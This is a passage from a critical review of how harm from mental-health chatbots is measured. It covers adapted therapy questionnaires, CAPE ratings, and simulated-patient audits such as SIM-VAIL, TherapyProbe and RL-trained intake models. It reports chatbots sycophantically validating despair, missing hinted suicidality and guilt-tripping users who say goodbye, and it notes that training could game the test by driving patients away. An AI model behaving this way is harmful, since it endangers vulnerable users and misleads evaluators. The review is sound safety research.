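Another problem is that the list, which comes from therapy, counts falling engagement as a risk. This makes sense in therapy, where a patient who stops coming may be missing treatment they need. But a woman who uses a chatbot less because she has started phoning her friend again is doing well, and treating her absence as a danger sign would give the company a respectable excuse to try to win her back.

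Nearly all the signs describe the person's state, not the chatbot's replies. If a chatbot agrees with someone that the neighbours are sending signals, that person may feel understood, trust the chatbot completely and look forward to the next conversation. Most of the signs about the relationship would then suggest things were going well, and the rater would have to notice the trouble from a few other signs, such as the one for psychotic-like experiences.

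Steenstra and Bickmore proposed using the taxonomy to monitor real users, compare chatbots, look for unexpected outcomes, and test chatbots on simulated patients. Steenstra and colleagues later ran tests on simulated patients. Each use requires somebody to turn a phrase such as "hopelessness level" into a rule that two people would apply the same way.

### From a questionnaire item to a harm check

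The NEQ's hopelessness factor is a good one to try this on, because Rozental and colleagues link hopelessness to depression and suicidality. It has four items, which between 19% and 25% of their respondents endorsed:

- "I experienced more hopelessness"
- "I stopped thinking that things could get better"
- Starting to think that the problem they wanted help with "could not be made any better"
- "I stopped thinking help was possible"

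Making a harm check from them takes six steps, and the questionnaire provides less and less as the steps go on.

| Step | What the NEQ supplies | What a designer must invent |
|---|---|---|
| Name the construct | A loss of belief that things can improve | Little, apart from wording for people who weren't seeking help |
| Choose the evidence | The person's own answers | Rules for reading a transcript |
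| Define the baseline and time window | Wording about change ("more", "stopped") | A starting score and dates for comparison |
| Rate severity | Impact from 0 to 4 | A threshold for a positive result |
| Record attribution | Treatment or other circumstances | More choices of cause |
| Set the response | Nothing | Who acts, how soon, and what they do |

The second step is easy if the designer can question users and hard if there is only a transcript. The woman might type "nothing ever changes" and mean only the rota at work. She might also type less as she loses hope, so the transcript would contain fewer hopeless remarks as she got worse. Two people would need to agree on which remarks show hopelessness before anyone wrote a program to count them.

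It is hard to choose a reliable baseline for a chatbot user. The NEQ doesn't need one, because patients look back over a course of treatment and report what changed. A chatbot user may not have a clear starting point, and many people probably start talking to a chatbot about their feelings during an unusually bad week. Most of them would feel somewhat better a month later whatever they did, so a baseline taken in that first week could hide some harm. Updating the baseline doesn't solve the problem. If the woman's hopelessness rises by one point a month and the company resets her baseline every month, a flag for shifts of more than one point will never go off, even though she is six points worse after half a year.

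A chatbot's maker also has to distinguish a bad evening from a lasting change. It could repeat the questions at every assessment, as in the trial reported in *Schema therapy versus treatment as usual for outpatients with difficult-to-treat depression*, and count a change as lasting only after two high scores in a row.

The NEQ's 0-to-4 severity scale rates how badly an effect has affected the person, while the taxonomy's 1-to-10 scale rates how strong the effect is. A man who has been hopeless for years may be certain that nothing can improve but say that this hardly affects him. Both ratings are useful, but a designer who uses them shouldn't treat them as the same measure.

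*Side effects of the metacognitive training for depression* let patients attribute adverse effects to the training under study, their other therapies, or other circumstances. A chatbot user could similarly choose among the chatbot, other treatment, and other circumstances, and should probably be allowed to choose several or say that they don't know.

In a finished check, adults who have agreed to take part might rate their hopelessness from 0 to 10 before they start and once a week for eight weeks. The result is positive if someone's rating is at least three points above their starting score for two weeks in a row. That person then says what they think caused the change, and within two days a clinician reads their recent conversations and calls the person. Anyone who reports suicidal thoughts gets a call the same day, whatever their score. These numbers are guesses. A designer would have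 to test them on real users and find out how many people the clinicians could call.

### What the six NEQ factors leave out

The hopelessness part of the NEQ applies fairly well to chatbots. Other parts only make sense if there is a therapist, a treatment plan or an end date, and most chatbot users have none of these.

**Failure** needs the least change because none of its three items mentions treatment. The items cover lower self-esteem, lost faith in oneself and feeling less competent.

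The ten **symptoms** items are nearly as easy, because worry and bad sleep are the same whether someone has been talking to a person or a chatbot. The exception is the item on whether "the issue I was looking for help with got worse", because some users weren't looking for help with a particular issue, such as a man who opened a chatbot to draft a letter and ended up talking about his divorce.

Both **stigma** items also make sense when "treatment" is replaced with "using a chatbot". *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of people who use AI for emotional support, includes similar questions about whether they judge themselves for it and whether they worry that others would.

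The wording of the two dependency items also suits chatbots, but two items are too few. They measure whether someone thinks they have become dependent on the treatment or the therapist, and a person can be dependent without thinking so. The same 2026 survey has new items on more concrete signs, such as finding it hard to use AI less.

**Quality** is the largest factor and applies least well to chatbots. Four of its 11 items are about the therapist and the other seven are about the treatment. A user can lose confidence in a chatbot, but "I did not always understand my treatment" doesn't apply to someone who isn't in treatment. One item should perhaps be reversed. Patients can report that they "did not form a closer relationship" with their therapist as a negative effect, but for a lonely user of a companion character, a very close relationship may be the concern.

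Rewording the NEQ's items would not fill its gaps either. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 30 people (11%) had had negative experiences using a chatbot for mental health support. These included flattery, wrong information, unwanted topics that kept coming back, and feeling misunderstood. The NEQ has an item on the patient not understanding the therapist but none on the therapist not understanding the patient. It also has no item for the loss some users feel when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot they are attached to.

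Chatbot use has no set end date, which affects every factor. A therapist can hand over the NEQ after the last session, but someone may use a chatbot for years and stop without deciding to. Steenstra notes that many harm instruments are suitable only for the end of treatment. He describes one exception, EVAD, a clinician-led interview from 2024 designed for use throughout a trial. It covers how long each event lasted, how severe it was, how far the treatment was involved, and whether anyone could have expected it. EVAD is closer to what a chatbot check needs, but a clinician has to interview each person.

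### Whether it makes sense to treat a chatbot as treatment

Someone could accept all these repairs and still object that the approach wrongly treats a general assistant as therapy. Nobody diagnosed the user, chose a method or agreed on a goal. Most people open ChatGPT to get something done, and they haven't consented to anyone tracking 60 of their mental states. Also, if a company announces that its assistant has passed a test for the side effects of psychotherapy, many people will reasonably conclude that it provides psychotherapy.

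The usual reply is that researchers can record harm from a chatbot without calling it treatment, just as a furniture company can record falls by people standing on its chairs without calling the chairs ladders.

Two surveys have already collected reports on this basis, without requiring anyone to decide what correct treatment would have been. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024) surveyed people who had experienced psychological harm from conversational AI, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Participants described one such occasion, including the product, what they were using it for, the behaviour that had affected them, its effect, and whether they thought the developers had intended the behaviour. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which covers 185 reports, relatives and partners could fill in a form about somebody else. The form included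 questions on whether the person had come to think the AI was conscious and whether they had withdrawn from other people.

The reply is right about recording events, but these surveys show that dropping the treatment framework can also mean losing useful parts of the therapy questionnaires. One question on the relatives' form is how the person's behaviour or emotions changed "after connecting with the AI". This wording implies that there was a change and suggests that the AI caused it. The NEQ lets patients attribute an effect to other circumstances, and a survey about an ordinary consumer product needs that option just as much. Such surveys also attract people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them, so the responses can reveal kinds of harm but can't show how common those harms are.

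Clinicians accept the fear that exposure therapy causes because trials have shown that the therapy helps patients. If a general assistant leaves people more anxious, its maker can't justify the anxiety in the same way without evidence that the assistant helps them. So a company that insists its product isn't treatment should arguably face a stricter standard for distress, at least until it has such evidence.

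The objection is strongest against checking everyone. Asking all users of a general assistant about hopelessness every week would be intrusive, and most of the answers would be useless. It would be more reasonable to ask people who often bring it emotional problems, if they agree. But to find them, the company would first have to analyse what people talk about, which raises a privacy problem.

### Questionnaires adapted for chatbot users

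There is only one known adaptation of the NEQ, INEP or UE-ATR for chatbot users, and no one appears to have validated it. In *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters*, Schillings, Meissner and colleagues (2023) planned to use an 18-item INEP in a German trial of ELME, a scripted chatbot that teaches mindfulness and stress management in two short sessions a day for three weeks. They adapted the questionnaire to the chatbot and removed the items about a therapist.

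Removing the item on being physically attacked was reasonable. But the original INEP also has an item on feeling addicted to the therapist, which would be better reworded for a chatbot than removed. Schillings and colleagues cite evidence of reliability only for the original questionnaire, which former psychotherapy patients had filled in. An instrument that works well with one group can work badly with another, especially after its items have been changed.

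The trial did little to fill this gap. Schillings, Meißner and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of a Chatbot-Based Intervention on Stress and Health-Related Parameters* that half of the 118 participants used the chatbot and that it did not significantly reduce their stress. They describe the other questionnaires and their results but not the adapted INEP. Even a full report would have been of limited use here, because the trial excluded anyone who had a diagnosed mental disorder or was in psychotherapy, and ELME's replies followed fixed rules.

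Researchers have used the NEQ in similar studies, but not to check chatbot conversations for harm. *Acceptability and Feasibility of Online Support Groups for Mental Health Promotion* used the short version, with the wording slightly changed to suit groups. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* used the 20-item version after an online course in which participants were randomly assigned to receive feedback written by a language model or by a therapist. They had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them, and they didn't know who or what wrote their feedback. They could attribute a bad effect to "the treatment" but not to the AI, so only a comparison between the groups could show whether the AI's feedback made a difference.

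The same trial's researchers report an internal consistency of 0.88 for the NEQ but, like Herzog and colleagues, warn against reading much into it. A developer could reword the NEQ for chatbots, get an equally high figure, and learn very little about whether the reworded version detects harm.

To get more useful evidence, researchers would first ask chatbot users to read the items aloud and explain what each one means to them, as Rozental and colleagues did with five people for the original. They would then need to check whether people give similar answers a few days apart, and whether those who report more negative effects are worse off a few months later. Evidence on that last question is missing for the original instruments too, so a chatbot version can't rely on theirs.

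### CAPE: rating the chatbot instead of the user

Some researchers rate the product instead, because measuring people is difficult. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* (Sobowale and Humphrey, 2025) introduced the Conversational Agent for Psychotherapy Evaluation (CAPE), a framework with 34 items in eight sections, covering topics such as privacy, rapport, accessibility and crisis response. Most items are answered yes or no and scored 1 or 0, and each section's score is the average of its items.

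They tried it on four customised versions of ChatGPT that members of the public had set up as therapists or psychologists. Each researcher talked to every chatbot twice, once as a depressed man and once as a mother with postpartum depression, for a total of 16 conversations. They worked the test questions into the conversations. For example, when a chatbot asked about the character's social life, the researcher might ask the chatbot whether it was a friend. They usually left a suicidal remark until last so that it wouldn't affect the earlier replies.

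All four chatbots were good at building rapport. Two had CBT in their names, but neither used its techniques. In all 16 conversations, the chatbot recommended contacting another person after the suicidal remark, though the researcher often had to ask again to find out how. When the researcher said that depression had made it hard to get out of bed and look after themselves, the chatbots recognised a need for more help in only 11 of the 16 conversations. The tests date from June 2024, so the scores apply to models that OpenAI has since replaced.

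CAPE has practical advantages over any check described so far. Holding and scoring one conversation took under 40 minutes, the test didn't need participants who were ill, and the two raters agreed well on the same transcripts (kappa of 0.81 to 0.87). Raters can agree much more easily on whether a chatbot recommended a professional than on whether someone they don't know has lost hope.

But a chatbot's CAPE score doesn't show whether its users have been harmed. A chatbot gets credit for being warm, free and available on a phone, all of which also make it easier to talk to late into the night, every night. All four chatbots scored 0 for therapeutic approach. That makes the advertising misleading for the two that claimed to offer CBT, but it doesn't in itself mean that anyone was hurt. Sobowale and Humphrey also acknowledge that CAPE doesn't penalise inaccurate information.

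Product ratings can get closer to measuring harm if the tester looks for it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes instructions for the tester to play a lonely, depressed user who gradually tries to make the chatbot their main emotional support, and to see whether the chatbot encourages this. This tests for a specific harm that CAPE's general items on rapport and boundaries could easily miss. It still measures only the chatbot's behavior, and researchers would have to follow real users to find out how many become dependent on a chatbot that fails the test.

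## 2026: simulated patients used to look for harm before release

Before a chatbot is released, its developer has no users to ask about harm. Testers can pretend to be patients, as Sobowale and Humphrey did, but they aren't depressed and don't get worse afterwards. Some researchers have therefore had a second language model play the patient, because it can keep a running record of an imaginary person's mental state for weeks. Steenstra and Bickmore suggested this in May 2025, and Steenstra and colleagues published results from trying it in February 2026.

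### The patients and the six conditions

The simulated patients all had alcohol use disorder. The researchers chose this disorder because it is a major public health problem and because one common treatment, motivational interviewing, has a detailed manual for scoring how well a therapist delivers it. In motivational interviewing, the therapist draws out the patient's own reasons for changing instead of arguing for change.

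An earlier study of 1,484 people with alcohol dependence found five types of patient, from young adults with few other problems to people with long, severe histories. Steenstra and colleagues created three simulated patients of each type: one who saw no problem with their drinking, one who was thinking about changing, and one who had already started to change. Each of the 15 had an age, a job, a drinking history and starting scores from 1 to 5 for ten psychological states, such as hopelessness, craving and confidence in staying sober. Patients of the more common types went through treatment more often, for a total of 30 courses of treatment in each condition.

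Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played every patient. The six conditions were:

- plain ChatGPT (GPT-5), which had no instructions except on the length of its replies
- ChatGPT with a therapy prompt, which told the same model to use motivational interviewing and how to handle a crisis
- Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same therapy prompt
- the "Psychologist" character on Character.AI, which had already had over 91 million conversations with users
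- a US government booklet about drinking, which the simulated patient "read" in pieces and reacted to
- a deliberately harmful control, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had instructions to shame patients and never show empathy

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models to replace the ones tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what people use now, though the method is of more lasting interest.

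### From one session to the next

One simulated patient might be a man who believes he is beyond help. Before his session, a language model fills in a recovery questionnaire as he would, to provide a baseline for his drinking, outlook, self-care, relationships and material circumstances.

The session then runs for up to 48 messages from each side. After each message from the chatbot, the model playing the patient goes through five steps:

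1. It interprets the message in the light of his beliefs. If the chatbot suggests giving up alcohol completely, he may take this as an impossible demand that sets him up to fail.
2. It updates the ten scores, perhaps raising his hopelessness from 4 to 5.
3. It writes down why they changed.
4. It picks a way for him to cope with the feeling, such as changing the subject.
5. It writes his reply.

Another model checks each of his messages for signs of a crisis. If it finds any, a further check tests whether the chatbot followed the crisis steps from the May 2025 list.

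Afterwards, one model fills in two questionnaires on the patient's behalf about his relationship with the therapist, and another scores the transcript against the motivational interviewing manual.

Next, a model simulates the man's following week. It writes a journal entry for the seven days, updates his ten scores again, and selects any adverse outcomes from a list of ten, which includes relapse, self-harm, worse relationships, dropping out of treatment and suicide. For each outcome selected, it estimates how much the therapist's actions, treatment in general, the man's own actions and outside circumstances contributed. His next session starts from his state at the end of the week, unless he has quit treatment or died.

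Dividing the blame four ways improves on the NEQ's two choices. But a simulated patient's attribution can't be right or wrong in the way a real patient's can. If the man relapses and blames the therapist, the same model has generated both the relapse and its cause.

### The totals, and who stayed long enough to be counted

Steenstra and colleagues planned 720 sessions, but only 369 took place because so many simulated patients dropped out or died. They ranked the conditions, except the harmful control, by total adverse outcomes. Plain ChatGPT had the fewest, with 217, and the booklet had the most, with 489. The therapy prompt seemed to make ChatGPT more dangerous, raising its total to 362. They suggest that telling a model to act as a therapist may weaken the general safeguards it learned in training.

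A simpler explanation for much of this ranking is that patients left treatment much faster in some conditions than in others, and a patient who has left can't add any more adverse outcomes to a condition's count.

The paper reports first-session dropouts as coefficients from a Poisson regression, a statistical model for counts. A coefficient of c means e^c times as many dropouts as in the harmful control, where all 30 patients dropped out after one session. Plain ChatGPT's coefficient was −0.57, which means about 17 dropouts (30 × e^−0.57). The same calculation gives the other dropout figures below, and the last column comes from a similar set of coefficients for adverse outcomes.

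| Condition | Adverse outcomes over the whole course | Dropouts after session 1 (of 30) | Adverse outcomes after session 1 (harmful control = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ChatGPT | 217 | 17 | 73 |
| Gemini, therapy prompt | 262 | 12 | 74 |
| Character.AI | 268 | 13 | 73 |
| ChatGPT, therapy prompt | 362 | 8 | 82 |
| Booklet | 489 | 2 | 68 |

The conditions whose patients did not drop out had the highest total number of adverse outcomes. After the first session, when all patients had had the same number of sessions, the booklet had the fewest adverse outcomes. At that point, ChatGPT had about an eighth more adverse outcomes with the therapy prompt than without it, but over the whole course it had two-thirds more.

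Dividing each total by the number of sessions would help, but the paper doesn't give that number for each condition. Plain ChatGPT had at most 69 sessions (30 in the first week, then up to three more for each of the 13 patients who hadn't dropped out), so it had at least 3.1 adverse outcomes per session. The booklet lost only two patients after the first week, so it had at most 114 sessions and at least 4.3 adverse outcomes per session. Both true rates could be much higher, depending on when the remaining patients dropped out, so we can't tell which condition was worse per session.

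The p-values for these comparisons (below .001) make the differences look more certain than they are, because Poisson regression assumes that counts vary only as much as random events at a steady rate would. Counts will vary more than that when some patients stay for one week and others for four.

Scores on the recovery questionnaire have a related problem. They rose significantly with plain ChatGPT and Gemini and fell with the booklet, but patients who had quit didn't fill in the next questionnaire. If those who were doing badly were more likely to quit, the average would rise even if nobody improved.

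The harmful control was an abusive therapist program designed to humiliate people. In the first session, patients talking to Character.AI had about 12 times as many self-harm crises as patients in the harmful control, and those talking to plain ChatGPT had about 23 times as many. Steenstra and colleagues attribute this to patients leaving the abusive therapist before they could express that much distress. Counting only crises would therefore have made the harmful control look like the safest program tested.

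### Co-rumination

Steenstra and colleagues also read the conversations in which patients seemed to be losing touch with reality. They found the main cause was co-rumination, which means repeatedly going over the same distress with someone without moving towards a solution.

In the Character.AI conversations, this happened in three stages. At first, a patient described depression as being trapped, and the chatbot adopted the image by suggesting ways out of the imaginary place. The patient rejected each suggestion in bleaker terms than the last. Later, a patient compared their mind to a machine that produces pain, and the chatbot began to reason from the comparison as though it were fact. By the end, the chatbot was agreeing with a patient's belief that they were worthless, and after that session the simulation recorded the patient's suicide.

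Few of the early replies would have looked alarming on their own. Good therapists often take up a patient's metaphor, and doing so once or twice can show that they understand. But the chatbot never left the metaphor to ask about the person. One of the clinicians and students who reviewed conversations from the study said that the chatbot reflected a lot when it could have redirected the patient.

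Steenstra and colleagues blame sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user, and call the result "AI psychosis". Sycophancy is a plausible cause, though they didn't test it. The label is more doubtful, because agreeing with a comparison isn't the same as confirming a delusion. Someone who says depression is like being trapped underground doesn't usually believe they are underground. Researchers have built separate tests for whether chatbots confirm delusions.

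It is also unclear how much the chatbot contributed to the spiral. Another reviewer described one exchange as two AIs stuck in a loop. A real patient might get bored, log off or ask for something more useful, but a language model can keep extending a metaphor until the session ends. Crises of this kind occurred 13 times with Character.AI, 12 with ChatGPT and the therapy prompt, 7 with plain ChatGPT, 4 with the booklet and 2 with Gemini. A booklet can't agree with what a patient says, so in those four cases the model playing the patient must have reached a crisis without a sycophantic partner.

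The program that counted these crises was weakest at recognizing when people were losing touch with reality. Steenstra and colleagues tested it on 40 Reddit posts, and it classified 37 correctly. It labelled three of the ten posts about losing touch with reality as no crisis and made no other errors. It therefore raised no false alarms, although the researchers describe it as slightly prone to them, which would be a safer fault than missing crises.

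### How far a simulated patient can stand in for a real one

Six professionals and three graduate students, all with experience or knowledge of treating substance use disorders, rated the realism of 30 first sessions. Their average rating was 3.77 out of 5. They gave 3.47 to the statement that the patient could be mistaken for a real one and 4.27, their highest rating, to the journals and adverse outcomes.

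That last rating is easy to misread as evidence that the simulated relapse rate is realistic. A clinician can recognise that a relapse after a cruel session makes sense, but she can't tell from one story how often it would happen. A set of thirty plausible stories could still contain ten times as many relapses as would really occur.

The simulation seems to have exaggerated harm. Leaving out the harmful control, 13 of the 150 simulated courses of treatment ended in suicide within four weeks, including four in which the patient had only been reading a booklet. The death rate in real treatment for alcohol problems is far lower, so the counts can't be forecasts of what would happen to users. They could still rank the chatbots correctly if the model exaggerated equally in every condition. But the model read the transcript before writing the events of the patient's next week, so it may well have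 added more disasters when the transcript was more dramatic, whether or not a real person would have been hurt.

The researchers' other check on the simulated patients is close to circular. They told the model how hopeless each patient was, then had it fill in a standard hopelessness questionnaire as that patient. The questionnaire scores matched the assigned levels almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97). This is good evidence that the model can stay in character, but not that a real person's hopelessness would rise and fall in response to the same messages.

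Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including the possibility that one language model is more easily persuaded by another than a human would be. They argue that a chatbot that agrees with a simulated patient's despair can also agree with a real patient's. They are right, and such a result is a good reason to delay a release and investigate. But their argument doesn't justify concluding that a chatbot with a low total is safe, or making any claim about how many users would be hurt.

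The study also had no human therapist for comparison. Nine engineers, safety testers, clinicians and policy experts tried a dashboard of the results, and this comparison was the missing feature they requested most often. Without it, nobody can say whether 217 adverse outcomes would be a good or bad result for 30 patients with serious drinking problems.

Steenstra and colleagues call it essential to adapt the NEQ and the UE-ATR checklist for AI, and they drew on both when they wrote their list of adverse outcomes. But they don't list the NEQ among the study's outcome measures, and the appendices contain no NEQ scores. They mention measuring negative effects after each session and report that the severity of these effects differed between conditions (F = 4.08, p = .002), without naming the questionnaire. It is therefore unclear whether the simulated patients ever answered the NEQ, or which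 items accounted for the difference.

The list of ten outcomes also leaves out dependence on the therapist, a harm that both instruments cover. Its only entry about staying in treatment is dropout, so a patient who couldn't stop talking to the chatbot would have looked like a success.

### SIM-VAIL

Researchers can also use a simulated patient just to provoke the chatbot, without trying to work out what happens to the patient afterwards. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, with a test called SIM-VAIL. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which replies that would help most people make one user's particular problem worse. For example, enthusiasm about a business plan is usually harmless, but it could seriously harm someone who is manic and hasn't slept for three days.

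Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 users, each with a different combination of one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, getting help with something risky or relying on the chatbot emotionally. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 measures, including one for overall concerning behaviour.

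Chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. They did better with healthy users who had the same six aims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

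Scores also rose as conversations went on. Some of this rise occurred because the model playing the user had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a failure, so it is weaker evidence of a harmful loop than a rise without those instructions would be.

An experiment within the conversations gave a more convincing result. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more, then continued the conversation twice, once from the original reply and once from a safer rewrite. After the rewrite, the chatbot's replies over the next five turns were on average about 0.4 points less concerning. The effect is small, but the two versions were identical up to that reply, so the rewrite probably caused it. A check that stopped one bad reply could also make later ones slightly better.

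These findings depend on how reliable the model judge's scores are. Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of single exchanges, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the judge's (0.49). The correlation between two doctors rating the same exchange was lower still (0.41), so Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as another clinician. But the doctors agreed so poorly with each other that this is a weak standard. Part of the reason may be that none of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who rated whole conversations agreed with the judge much better (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), but he was the paper's first author and had helped to write the user profiles and choose the measures.

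Two model judges from different companies agreed far more closely, at 0.91. This could mean that both are accurate, or that models trained on similar text make similar mistakes. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used four of the tested chatbots as judges, each scored its own replies lower for concerning behaviour than the other judges did.

This matters for the top of the ranking because Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored best and played the users. The researchers therefore tested it again with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, which they note is still below GPT-5's 3.02. But that 3.02 came from tests by the Claude models, so a fair comparison would need GPT-5 to test the other chatbots as well.

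Weilnhammer and colleagues also suggest that making a chatbot more empathetic, so that it is less likely to help users do something dangerous, might make users more dependent on it. This is a reasonable worry, but they didn't test it. Their results mostly suggest the opposite, because chatbots that did badly on one risk tended to do badly on others. A single underlying factor accounted for 62% of the variation in the 13 scores. A second factor, which separated dependence and reassurance from stigma and harm to others, accounted for less than 9%. Testing for the trade-off would require making one chatbot warmer and measuring both risks before and after.

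### TherapyProbe

Researchers can also use simulated patients to search for a chatbot's weak points. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-source mental health chatbots this way for six kinds of failure, drawn partly from research on harm caused by psychotherapy. At every turn the simulated patient could choose among six moves, such as expressing more distress, asking for validation or disclosing a crisis. A search program tried many sequences of moves and returned to the ones that had led to failures.

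The search found 67 distinct routes to failure. The most common kind, accounting for 19 of them, was the "validation spiral", in which the chatbot keeps telling an increasingly hopeless person that their feelings are understandable and never offers another way of seeing things. This pattern is much the same as co-rumination, which was found with different chatbots and a different patient model.

The result on suicidal thoughts is the most useful. When the tester mentioned suicide directly, the three chatbots gave suitable crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time. But all three missed the danger in some conversations where the patient only hinted at it over several turns. Testing only direct statements would not have revealed these failures.

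The number of routes found depends on the search method. Choosing moves at random with the same amount of computing found only 29 routes, so the figure of 67 doesn't measure how dangerous the chatbots are. The search also favoured moves that led to failures, and one available move was for the patient to become more distressed. TherapyProbe can therefore show that a chatbot responds badly to someone who is getting worse, but not that the chatbot caused the decline.

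Its failure detector was also far from perfect, with an F1 score of 0.71 against labels from human raters. F1 combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of real failures it caught, and a perfect score is 1. Three practitioners then read 12 of the failed conversations and agreed in ten cases on whether there was something to worry about. That supports the general idea, but the detector had flagged all 12 conversations, so they can't show how many failures it missed.

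### Training a model on simulated patients

Developers can also use scores from simulated patients to train a chatbot. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) did this at Google for the first interview with a psychiatric patient. Their model interviewed simulated patients, a second model graded the transcripts against a clinical rubric, and training reinforced the behaviour that earned higher grades. The aims were accurate diagnosis, good communication and clinical safety.

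For the safety tests, expert panels agreed on lists of 21 clinical risks and 18 relational skills, and the researchers used these to write 256 difficult cases. The trained model underestimated the urgency of an acute risk in 12.9% of the cases, compared with 30.5% before training. It missed warning signs in 6.2%, down from 10.9%. These figures measure an interviewer's mistakes, which is sensible for a single interview. Dependence and deterioration take longer to appear, so a developer would need other measures for a chatbot that people use every night.

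Schmidgall and colleagues did more than the other three teams to check their simulation against people. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in text conversations with the model before and after training, without knowing which version they were using. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts and preferred the trained model in 46 of 60 pairs. So what the model learned from simulated patients carried over to conversations with humans, although it still recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 46.7% of those conversations.

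Psychiatrists playing patients may not behave as real patients would. The trained model typically took 60 turns to finish an interview, while the original model took 8. A psychiatrist playing a patient will probably answer all 60 questions, but someone in crisis might give up after 15, possibly before being asked about suicide.

A chatbot trained on simulated patients can also learn to exploit any flaw in the scoring. Steenstra and colleagues suggest rewarding chatbots for preventing bad outcomes in their simulation, but warn that developers could end up training models to pass the test. With their current totals, a chatbot could score well by making patients quit after the first session.

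## 2025 to 2026: checking for dependence on the chatbot

Steenstra and colleagues' simulation had no way to record that a patient couldn't stop talking to the chatbot. Psychotherapy questionnaires cover dependency briefly, through two items in the NEQ and the INEP item "I feel addicted to my therapist".

Clinicians use "dependence" to mean that a patient has become less able to cope without the therapist, not just that the patient likes the therapist or looks forward to the next session. In *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, a few clinicians described patients who had benefited from treatment but had become less able to manage alone, and they thought long treatments were especially risky. *Mostly harmless?* also warns that patients in intensive therapy may rely too heavily on the therapist and lose the ability to solve problems for themselves.

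### Dependence on a therapist

Estimates of how many patients become dependent vary a lot. About one in ten of the people who tested the NEQ reported dependence. *Patients' care dependency in mental health care* (Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which 18% of current and former patients said they felt, or had felt, highly dependent on their therapist. In the random national sample surveyed for *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, such dependence was uncommon, but people who reported it often blamed the treatment.

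The highest figure, 45.2%, comes from *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program*, which gave the INEP to hospital patients with chronic or treatment-resistant depression. CBASP deliberately works with the relationship between patient and therapist, so some dependence is unsurprising. Most of it also seems to have been mild, since the average dependence score was 0.21 on a four-point scale starting at 0.

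How long dependence lasts probably determines whether it does harm. A woman who has panic attacks may need her therapist's support before she dares to get on a bus. If she still has to phone him before every bus ride two years later, the treatment has given her a new problem. Rozental and colleagues similarly note that dependence may help to establish the relationship with the therapist, but is unwanted if it stops the patient from ending treatment.

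To study this properly, Geurtzen and colleagues developed the Care Dependency Questionnaire, which has three parts. These are some of the statements they tried out:

- **Submissive dependency:** "I need advice from my therapist when I have to make a decision"
- **Need for contact:** "I dread ending the contact with my therapist at the end of the treatment"
- **Lack of perceived alternatives:** the treatment is the only thing the patient can hold on to

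The third part includes a possible explanation of how treatment could create dependence. People in couples tend to rate other possible partners as less attractive. Geurtzen and colleagues suggest that patients may likewise start to undervalue the support of friends and family once they have a professional to talk to.

Among 742 Dutch outpatients, those who were more dependent had worse symptoms but a better relationship with their therapist. The researchers questioned them only once, so it is unclear whether dependence kept people ill or ill people needed more help. *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)* (Glanert, Sürig and colleagues, 2021) followed 100 patients through an eight-week day programme for depression. Both dependence and depression fell during treatment. Patients with higher dependence tended to do less well, but the study was observational, and an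 earlier study by Geurtzen's group found no link between dependence and outcome.

The evidence fits the idea that early reliance is often harmless and lasting reliance is not, but doesn't establish it. It does suggest that a single high score means little, so a harm check should measure whether reliance is fading.

### What is different about a chatbot

A patient who sees a therapist once a week has to cope alone between sessions. This is partly because of cost, but it also gives her practice at coping. Someone with a chatbot can ask for reassurance at three in the morning and again ten minutes later. Round-the-clock help like this is normal with chatbots but rare in human care, where Geurtzen and colleagues list it among the suspected causes of dependence.

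Therapy also usually has an end that both people can prepare for. Nothing prompts a chatbot to suggest that a user is ready to stop, and its maker may have a reason to keep the user from stopping. Therapists who charge by the session also have a financial interest in longer treatment, but a company can test different messages on huge numbers of users and keep the ones that hold their attention. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps. In five of them, the chatbot used manipulative tactics, such as making users feel guilty, when they said goodbye, and these tactics increased engagement.

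Talking to a chatbot is also easier than talking to a person. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) point out that it carries no risk of rejection and doesn't require considering anyone else's needs. They worry that socially anxious people will therefore choose chatbots over people, which could slow their recovery. Someone who does this might feel better after each conversation but gradually lose friends.

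### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the first large trial to measure dependence on a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

The study randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Three groups typed, three spoke to a chatbot with a neutral voice, and three spoke to one with a more expressive voice and manner. In each set of three, one group discussed an assigned personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), one discussed an assigned impersonal topic, and one could talk about anything.

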